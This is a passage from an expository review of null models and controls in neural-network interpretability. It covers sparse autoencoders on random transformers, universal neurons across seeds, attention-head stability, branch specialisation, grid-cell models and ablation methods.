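Researchers now apply the same check to sparse autoencoders. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A common hypothesis is that the model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that it can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions because it uses only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

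It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength z for each entry in a long list of features, most of which it sets to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions d, each multiplied by its strength:

rebuilt x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant vector

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to lower

loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

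λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths. There are many more features than coordinates in the vector. One study used 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google whose vectors have 2,304 coordinates.

Nobody can interpret that many features by hand, so researchers have a second language model do it. The model sees passages in which a feature was active and writes a short explanation, such as "terms related to measurements". It then uses the explanation to predict where else the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

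### Random transformers with readable features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first posted in 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether such scores reveal learning. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose starting weights are public. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream of the normal model and of four altered versions.

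| Version | What differs from the trained model | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Training has not begun | The architecture and the original scale of the weights |
| Redrawn, including embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces every weight | The architecture, and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Redrawn, excluding embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces every weight except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens | The same, plus the trained vector for each token |
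| Noise control | Each token gets a fresh random vector every time it occurs | All the trained weights after that first step |

For each autoencoder, they scored 100 randomly chosen features. The scoring model received passages with certain tokens marked and predicted from the explanation whether those tokens activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat worse than the trained ones. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained models. For some of the models, Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text and found the same pattern.

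The noise control keeps nearly all of the trained weights but gives tokens no fixed vectors, and a trained network scored near chance under it. Untrained networks with fixed token vectors scored well. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on whether each token is represented consistently in the input.

Heap and colleagues had expected features of random models to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. They took the passages that activated a feature most and calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each token. The entropy of these shares is

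H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise. One feature from a late layer of a random model responds to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. It detects a string of letters, which a feature in the first layer could also do.

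Entropy alone does not measure learning either, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. Its features responded to many tokens, and nobody could explain why. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had an explanation that predicted those responses. Anyone using interpretability scores to argue that a language model has learned abstract concepts should look for such features and report how often they occur in a random model.

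Why do random networks have readable features at all? Text is already sparse, because any one word is absent from most sentences. If an input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, with the same strengths:

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

An autoencoder can find the new directions as easily as the original ones. Random networks may also add sparsity of their own. When Heap and colleagues fed structureless Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to describe with a few features as the output from structured data. They did not determine which of these effects matters more in random transformers.

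Two earlier results seem to conflict with those of Heap and colleagues. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare as words are. A simpler explanation may be that whether a knight stands on a given square depends on the moves played so far, so a network has to compute it, whereas a feature for "Stark" can be read directly from the input. If so, researchers could make interpretability scores more informative by testing for properties that cannot be read from any single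 token.

### Randomising the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well without finding most of the directions that the data was built from.

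Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first has a frozen decoder, which keeps its random directions throughout training. The second has a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The third has a frozen encoder, which keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

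They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and on Meta's larger Llama-3-8B, and tested them on interpretability, probing and causal editing. Probing measures how well the single best feature separates, say, positive from negative reviews. In causal editing, an experimenter replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

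The best restricted autoencoder scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal one. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The best restricted version varied between tests, as results for one common design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show.

| Autoencoder | Share of variation rebuilt | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
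| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These baselines are only partly random. The frozen decoder in the table drew its directions from a distribution matched to the model's real activations. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some direction at right angles to that start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every true feature is almost at right angles to a random start, so a soft-frozen decoder can move far towards real features. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, the baseline weakened only a little, with editing falling to 0.68 and probing to 0.64.

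An edit that does nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about 0.05 above that baseline, compared with 0.22 for the normal autoencoder, which scored 0.72. In layer 19 of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about what no edit would get, so their similar scores there are little evidence about the features.

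Normally trained autoencoders usually did better than partly random ones. Across 30 comparisons, they were significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. But the partly random autoencoders came within a few hundredths of the normal ones' scores of 0.72 on probing and 0.90 on interpretability, so scores that high are not by themselves strong evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's own features.

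Korznikov and colleagues tested the analysis tool, whereas Heap and colleagues tested the network. Gemma and Llama had certainly learned a great deal, and random features may do well because of that learning. If a model's activations differ clearly between positive and negative reviews, some of 73,728 random directions will happen to pick up the difference. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a particular feature is the model's own unit of sentiment, but not that the model represents sentiment. Autoencoders trained from different seeds also differ in the features they learn, which raises the same doubt. Running the frozen autoencoders on random transformers would show how much of each score comes from the model and how much from the number of features.

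### Preferences for faces and numbers before training

Even single units can look specialised before any learning. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, a convolutional network, and tested it on images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

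With so many units, some will pass any test by chance. At the threshold Baek and colleagues used, one in a thousand, about 43 would pass this way. The other units' preference for faces seems real, because the units also preferred faces in new sets of images and responded less when the parts of a face were scrambled. A classifier that read 465 of these units could tell faces from other things about as well as one that read the whole layer. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples, so the untrained network supplied only the information it used. A classifier that read units preferring other objects did about as well.

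Random networks also contain units selective for objects other than faces. Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 classes of object and found units selective for 39 of them, including the gazania flower. Classes whose images produced similar responses across the layer tended to have more such units (a correlation of 0.59). Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary combination of its inputs, and when all the images of a class share a simple layout, a few units will by chance respond more strongly to that class.

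The effect of training on the face units depended on the training images. The units' preference for faces became sharper when the images included a category of faces and weaker when the researchers had removed most faces. The number of face units fell in both cases, even though face detection improved when the training set included the face category. The number of face units alone is therefore a misleading measure of how training affected the network's ability to detect faces.

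The evidence on numbers is more disputed. In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the units in the last layer of a network trained to recognise objects were tuned to the number of dots in an image. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units without training and suggested that they could be the basis of an innate number sense. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, disputed the original claim because 12.8% of the units in their random network passed the test, more than in the trained one.

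Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units were a statistical illusion caused by using too few test images. Nasr and colleagues had used 336, seven for each combination of number and image style. With 20 per combination, the share of number units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

That explanation is incomplete. The test required a significant effect of number at the 1% level, so if its assumptions held, only about 1% of units would pass by luck. It also required no significant effect of image style, meaning the dots' size, shape and density. A test detects smaller effects with more images, so a unit that responds to number and very slightly to dot size will pass with 336 images and fail with several thousand. The units that stopped passing may have responded to number all along, but not only to number. This still counts against an abstract number sense,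 and the units' presence in the random network still shows that training on objects was not needed to produce them. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to count, 68% of its units passed the test, and about 60% still did with 100 images per combination.

The way number units respond can distinguish trained from untrained networks even when the number of such units does not. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that number units in an untrained network mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and that their responses were more variable than in a trained network. A unit whose activation rises with the amount of ink on the page would also prefer the largest number. Units that prefer intermediate numbers are harder to explain that way, and they were more common after training, as they are in monkeys.

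### What to keep and what to randomise

The comparison depends heavily on what the null model keeps, as it does with random-wiring models of pinwheels and shuffled maps of the mouse cortex. Heap and colleagues found that models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model with its true starting weights did, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. Someone who compared the trained model only with its starting weights might mistake an effect of weight size for evidence of learned features.

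Jang and colleagues used a stricter null model, shuffling the trained weights within each layer of AlexNet instead of drawing new ones. Shuffling keeps the same set of values, including any unusually large ones that Gaussian noise of the same variance would be unlikely to contain. If a regularity survives, those values are enough to produce it regardless of their arrangement. But the values came from training, so this would not show that the regularity existed before training. A control that keeps the trained embeddings has the same drawback, since a pattern that depends on them is partly learned.

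An untrained network also cannot serve as a null model for the side effects of training. If a trained language model has outlier channels and an untrained one does not, either the task or the optimizer could be responsible, since training introduces both. A better comparison would be a network trained in the same way on data with nothing useful to learn, like the shuffled labels that Adebayo and colleagues used. Even that network learns to memorise its data, so it may develop structures that help it do so.

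Finding a regularity in a suitable random network shows that it can arise without training, but not whether the trained network uses it. A random network already transforms its input, and training starts from that transformation. If a unit happens to prefer faces before training, later layers could come to rely on it, and the preference would then be a by-product that the network uses. To test this, researchers have to follow the units through training and then remove them.

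*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (Mistry, Strock and colleagues, 2023) compared a network's number units before and after it was first trained on numbers. The network had already learned to recognise objects, so its initial number units were not the product of random weights. Before number training, it named the number of dots in an image correctly 13% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards it was right 99.6% of the time. Of the top-layer units that had been selective for number at the start, only 2.9% still preferred the same number, 17% had switched to a different one, and 80% were no longer selective.

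Switching off the units that had kept their preference did not reduce accuracy, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it severely. The trained network therefore did not need the number units that had survived training. The original number units may still have helped it learn, since the 17% that switched preference could have been easier to retune than units with no preference. Mistry and colleagues could test this by removing all the original number units before training and measuring how quickly the network learns.

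## Repeating training with other seeds, settings and architectures

Comparing a trained network with a random one can reveal which patterns exist before training, but not which of the new ones would return if someone trained the network again. To find out, researchers repeat the training with a different seed. Many people take a pattern's return as a sign that it matters. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the idea that features and circuits are universal across models among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. (A circuit is a group of connected features that together do some job.)

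A few seeds are enough to rule out that a pattern is an accident of the starting weights. Suppose, for example, such an accident would produce the pattern in 10% of runs. The chance of seeing it in all five of five runs would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Running more seeds doesn't help distinguish between causes that every run shares. Suppose we expect a pattern in 90% of runs if the task requires it, and also in 90% of runs if the architecture forces it on the network. Each time the pattern appears, the odds that the task requires it are multiplied by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so even a thousand runs wouldn't change them. Now suppose we change the architecture, and expect the pattern in 80% of the new runs if the task requires it but in only 10% if the old architecture was forcing it. Seeing the pattern in one new run multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1, which is 8, and raises a probability of 50% to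 89%, while not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9 and lowers 50% to 18%.

The optimizer, the training data and the method of analysis can be shared causes too. Similarly, ferrets, tree shrews and galagos have a pinwheel density in common, perhaps simply because their brains grow by the same rules.

What the seed controls also matters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) released 45 new training runs of small Pythia models, using the seed to set both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Apart from some outliers, the runs trained in much the same way. In other studies every run sees the data in the same order, so a pattern that recurs across those runs might still depend on that order.

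A pattern can also recur in a different part of the network. Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a language model's hidden states, move to other coordinates when the seed changes. Researchers therefore have to match the parts of two networks by function rather than position.

### Neurons that come back

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each trained from a different seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each copy. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most with that neuron's activations.

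With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. As a null model, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry almost the same information, but no single one corresponds to a neuron. The score is then

excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

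averaged over the four other copies. They called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. In the small one, 4.2% did.

Many of the universal neurons are easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, others to position in the text, negation or places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. But very few neurons passed the test for universality, and Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

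*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the null model could explain why larger models appear to have fewer universal neurons. Suppose a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 in both a small model and a larger one, but the best random mixture reaches 0.25 in the small model and 0.35 in the larger one. The neuron would pass in the small model, with an excess of 0.55, and fail in the larger one, with an excess of 0.45, even though its match is equally good in both.

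In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three-quarters, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, but they report that switching off all the others had very little effect.

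That last result is hard to accept as it stands, because the non-universal neurons make up about 94% of the total. If it holds, GPT-2 barely needs most of its neurons, which would be a bigger discovery than the universal ones. Removing universal neurons might also matter more simply because, as Gurnee and colleagues had found, they tend to have large weights. Removing one should then do more damage than removing an average neuron, whether or not other models share it. A fairer control would switch off the same number of non-universal neurons with equally large weights.

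Recurrence doesn't rule out vestiges either, because if training leaves the same remnants every time, they will recur as reliably as working parts. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find many near-duplicates among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. One explanation they consider is that some duplicates helped earlier in training and no longer do anything.

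### Attention heads and the choice of optimizer

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which separately determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most and 5 for the largest. They recorded each head's attention pattern on a set of prompts, found the most similar head in the same layer of every copy trained with a different seed, and averaged those similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper models.

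These scores have no null model, and even unrelated heads would score fairly high. For example, a head that puts all its attention on the first token and one that puts all its attention on the current token have opposite patterns. They still agree at the first token, where there is nothing else to attend to, so their cosine similarity on a prompt of n tokens is 1/n, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the shrinking effect of this overlap may explain part of the fall. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours more, which makes a good match easier to find. The dip in the middle layers is probably real, but it may partly reflect how distinctive those heads are.

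Bali and colleagues trained matching models with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, and with AdamW, which adds a form of weight decay to Adam. In the deeper models, heads recurred considerably more reliably under AdamW, although the models predicted text about equally well. The task, data and architecture were the same, so how often a head recurs depends partly on the optimizer.

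A head that does not reappear when training is repeated may still be useful. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. Two networks can do the same job with different parts, but they may also be doing slightly different jobs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds first become more alike, then diverge, and later slowly converge again, but that the smaller models never complete the last step. Some of the internal differences between small models may therefore accompany differences in their predictions.

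### Autoencoders that disagree about the same model

With sparse autoencoders, researchers can repeat the analysis without retraining the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the text and its order the same and varied only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

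Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A smaller pair with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine of the smaller autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Universal neurons are rare across different language models, but here both autoencoders were trained on activations from the same language model, so differences between language models can't explain why the autoencoders' features differed. Some of the features that were missing from one autoencoder were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated. An interpretable feature may therefore be only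 one of several ways to divide up the activations.

How much this matters depends on what the other autoencoder learned instead. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, and it also did more harm to the model's predictions. Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed.

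For example, in three dimensions, one autoencoder might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The directions in each set are at right angles to one another and together can describe any point in the space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. In such a case, it would be wrong to call the region an artifact because the directions vary, or to treat the directions as the model's own units because the region recurs.

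The autoencoder's settings strongly affect these figures. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the same small Pythia model, with three seeds at each of three settings, and counted a feature as stable if it appeared in all three seeds. About 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 features per token, 56% when it could use 128, and about 3% when it could use 256. Most features in the last group were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only 16% were stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features matched between two seeds in an autoencoder with 512 features, 87% in one with 4,096 and 55% in one with 32,768. The largest also used twice as many features at a time, so its size may not be the only cause of the lower figure. A percentage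 of shared features therefore can't be treated as a fact about a language model unless these settings are given with it.

Lim and colleagues could predict fairly well from a single run which features would recur in other runs. Features with many close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since every run should be forced to find the isolated directions. They suggest that the crowded regions hold important concepts, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

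*Aligned Training* (2026) also increases agreement between autoencoders from different seeds, by tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder weights. This may be a real improvement, but agreement alone cannot prove it. If every run used the same fixed set of random directions, the autoencoders would agree perfectly without having learned any directions from the model. Repeating these comparisons on transformers with random weights would help show how much agreement comes from the text and the autoencoder alone.

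### Stripes in the last layer

Two studies of image networks varied the architecture, not just the seed. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) noticed that the weights in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 form horizontal stripes, while those in AlexNet do not. The stripes were so regular that they took them for a bug.

AlexNet also lacks the global average pooling that follows that layer in most modern image networks. Pooling averages each unit type over all positions in the image and so discards where anything was, while AlexNet passes on every position separately. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes were a learned way of keeping information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise erase.

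Researchers built a simplified network that reliably produced stripes and changed one thing at a time. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. We wouldn't expect a numerical bug to rotate with the images, so the stripes must depend on something in them, presumably that photographs usually have sky at the top and ground at the bottom. When the researchers removed pooling, the stripes disappeared. Both results also held in InceptionV1 and ResNet50. In VGG19, the stripes rotated with the images but remained when pooling was removed.

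The stripes therefore seem to come from the data and the architecture together, but two results complicate this explanation. VGG19 has stripes without that pooling step. And when Petrov and colleagues averaged only across each row, which keeps vertical position, the stripes vanished from the last layer but remained clear in the layer before. They found this surprising, but earlier pooling steps might account for it, since these also lose some information about position.

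None of these experiments tested whether the network uses the stripes. The version without pooling had 49 times as many weights in its final layer and overfitted, so we can learn little from its performance about what the stripes contribute. One could instead take a trained network with stripes, even out the weights of each filter from top to bottom, and measure the loss of accuracy.

### Branches that specialise

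The designers of AlexNet split its early layers into two branches to train it on two graphics chips. In the first layer, one branch learned to detect black-and-white edges and the other learned to detect colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division appears whenever AlexNet is retrained, as well as in other architectures whose first layers have two branches and with a different collection of photographs.

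"Branch Specialization" examined InceptionV1, whose layers have four branches of unequal size. In one layer, all 9 units that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. If each unit had landed in a branch at random, the probability of this would be about (32/256)⁹, or less than 1 in 100 million. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related units were in a branch with a fifth of the units, which is even less likely to happen by chance.

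The calculation rules out random placement, but something other than branching could still have caused the specialisation. The specialised branches also have larger filters, covering 5 by 5 positions instead of 3 by 3 or 1 by 1, which may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that the branch with large filters specialised in colour in one layer and in curves in the other, even though the two layers contain similar features. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports specialisation in later layers too, including in a branch with 1-by-1 filters.

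Voss and colleagues then analysed networks whose first layers have no branches, to see which first-layer units connect strongly to the same second-layer units. The main division was between colour and black-and-white units, and the next seemed to be between units for coarse and fine detail. They predicted that a layer with four branches would also separate coarse from fine detail, and a small network they trained with four branches appeared to do so.

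This is better evidence than retraining AlexNet with more seeds, because the division appears even without the branches that seemed to cause it. Branches seem to make an existing division visible rather than create it. However, all these networks are convolutional and trained on photographs, so the division may come from how colour and brightness vary in photographs rather than from the need to classify them. Training on shuffled labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps, could help separate these explanations.

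### Do grid cells come from the task?

The sharpest dispute about recurrence concerns grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. As an animal moves around, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Many neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

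If networks trained on path integration reliably developed grid cells, that would be a reason to think the brain has them because it performs this task. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues set out to explain how grid-like patterns arise in networks trained to navigate. A longer 2023 paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, states that recurrent networks, which pass their activity back to themselves at each time step, develop hexagonal grid cells when they learn path integration with activations that cannot be negative.

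In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how general this is by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, optimizers, seeds and other settings. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, and had to estimate its position. Most networks learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that scored as a possible grid cell. The proportion is not a fair estimate for all possible networks, because the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have made grid cells more common.

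The form in which the network had to report its position mattered most. Grid cells did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of artificial place cells, each most active at one spot and less active further away. They appeared when each artificial place cell also had a surrounding ring of inhibition, but only for particular shapes of the ring. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells have no such ring.

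The ring matters for much the same reason as the inhibitor in Turing's account of spots and stripes. The target is a narrow bump minus a wider one. If both bumps have the same total weight, they cancel over long distances, and patterns with an intermediate spacing stand out. If they instead have the same height and one is twice as wide, the wider one has four times the total weight because it spreads in two dimensions. The broad, uniform part then dominates, and no spacing stands out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but their code used equal total weight. Networks trained on the equal-height version did not develop grids.

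The results also depended on the seed. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks within the range where the theory predicted grids. Only one did better than the usual successful networks, and two others with the same settings but different seeds did not. Grid spacing followed the width of the bumps. Nearly every network developed only one spacing, whereas the brain has several.

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues restated their conclusion that trained networks almost never develop grids unless researchers build them in by means unrelated to path integration. The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests, because Sorscher and colleagues' theory relies on pattern formation and gives the conditions under which grids appear. They still disagree about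 whether those conditions reasonably describe the brain's task or specify the answer in advance, and training more networks under the same conditions cannot settle that.

Later work confirms that a feature can recur across seeds and still depend on settings. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), every seed produced units with periodic firing fields. But one change to the model reduced the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and another left none. Place cells still appeared under nearly all the changes.

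*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of such theories, is more favourable to path integration. It describes several networks that develop a group of grid cells when trained on path integration, though it notes that the grids in one early result may have been no more regular than smoothed noise. The review argues that the need to represent position efficiently can produce hexagonal grids without path integration, but with axes that point in different directions. In the brain, grid cells with the same spacing have the same orientation, and adding path integration to the models reproduces this. The shared orientation is therefore better evidence for path integration than the grids themselves, because the need for efficiency alone does not predict it.

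## Removing a structure from a network, or preventing it from forming

A structure that forms with every random seed may still do nothing in the trained network. Ablation can show whether that network depends on the structure, while preventing it from forming shows whether a network can learn the task without it. The results can differ, because a trained network may depend on a structure that it could have learned the task without.

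### A unit that never changes

Suppose that a network computes

output = (a sum that depends on the input) + 5 × h

and that the unit h has the value 1 for every input. Setting h to zero lowers every answer by 5, so a network that was always right is now always wrong. Replacing h with its mean, which is 1, changes nothing. Both results are correct. The unit carries no information about the input, yet the network relies on its being 1.

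Like the constant offset of 50 described at the beginning, h is necessary for the finished network but not for the task. When retrained with h fixed at zero, the network can compensate by raising another adjustable constant by 5.

The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. A structure might help a network learn and then no longer be used. Removing it after training would not reduce performance, but preventing it from forming might make the network learn badly.

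Preventing a structure from forming also has weaknesses. Researchers have to change the loss, the data, the architecture or (as they have done for outlier channels) the optimizer, and any such change may affect performance for unrelated reasons. A network that does well without the structure may also have found a substitute for it, as squirrel monkeys without columns may have done. In that case the task does not need this particular structure, but it may well need the function that the structure and its substitute both perform.

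### Class-selective units

Researchers have tried both methods on class-selective units, which respond mainly to one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its mean activation for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

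Researchers switched off units one at a time in three image networks and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network for small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers.

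Overall accuracy can miss the effect of removing a structure. In a task with 1,000 equally common classes, getting every example of one class wrong lowers accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some single units matter for particular classes, although few matter much for overall accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to the method itself. An ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units at all. They ran a prevention experiment instead, adding a term to the loss:

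loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different seeds at each setting. The results below are for ResNet18, a common image network, trained with a penalty on 200 classes of small photographs.

| α | Mean selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
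| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |

Penalties stronger than these lowered accuracy. In a second network, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity to about a twentieth of its normal level, and accuracy fell by only 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of units. For example, two units might each respond to every class while the difference between them responds only to dogs. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity, and found that the penalty lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. This is expected because the output has to separate the classes. Selective single units seem to be largely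 unnecessary, even though the network still needs information about class.

The gain of two percentage points is weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful. Many penalties improve accuracy on new images by making it harder for a network to memorise its training examples, and this one may have worked the same way.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concluded from these experiments that the selectivity of single neurons may be a red herring. The title of *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) refers to a special role for these neurons at the start of training, which fits Biderman and colleagues' description of them as a vestigial remnant. Leavitt and Morcos's results are compatible with such a role, because their most accurate networks still had a mean selectivity of 0.22. An experiment could test for it by suppressing selectivity only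 at the start of training in some networks and only afterwards in others, then comparing the two groups.

### How ablation misleads

The constant unit shows that the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Because h is never zero, setting it to zero gives the later parts of the network an input that never occurred in training, and the damage is partly due to their response to that unfamiliar input. Many researchers prefer to use the mean for this reason.

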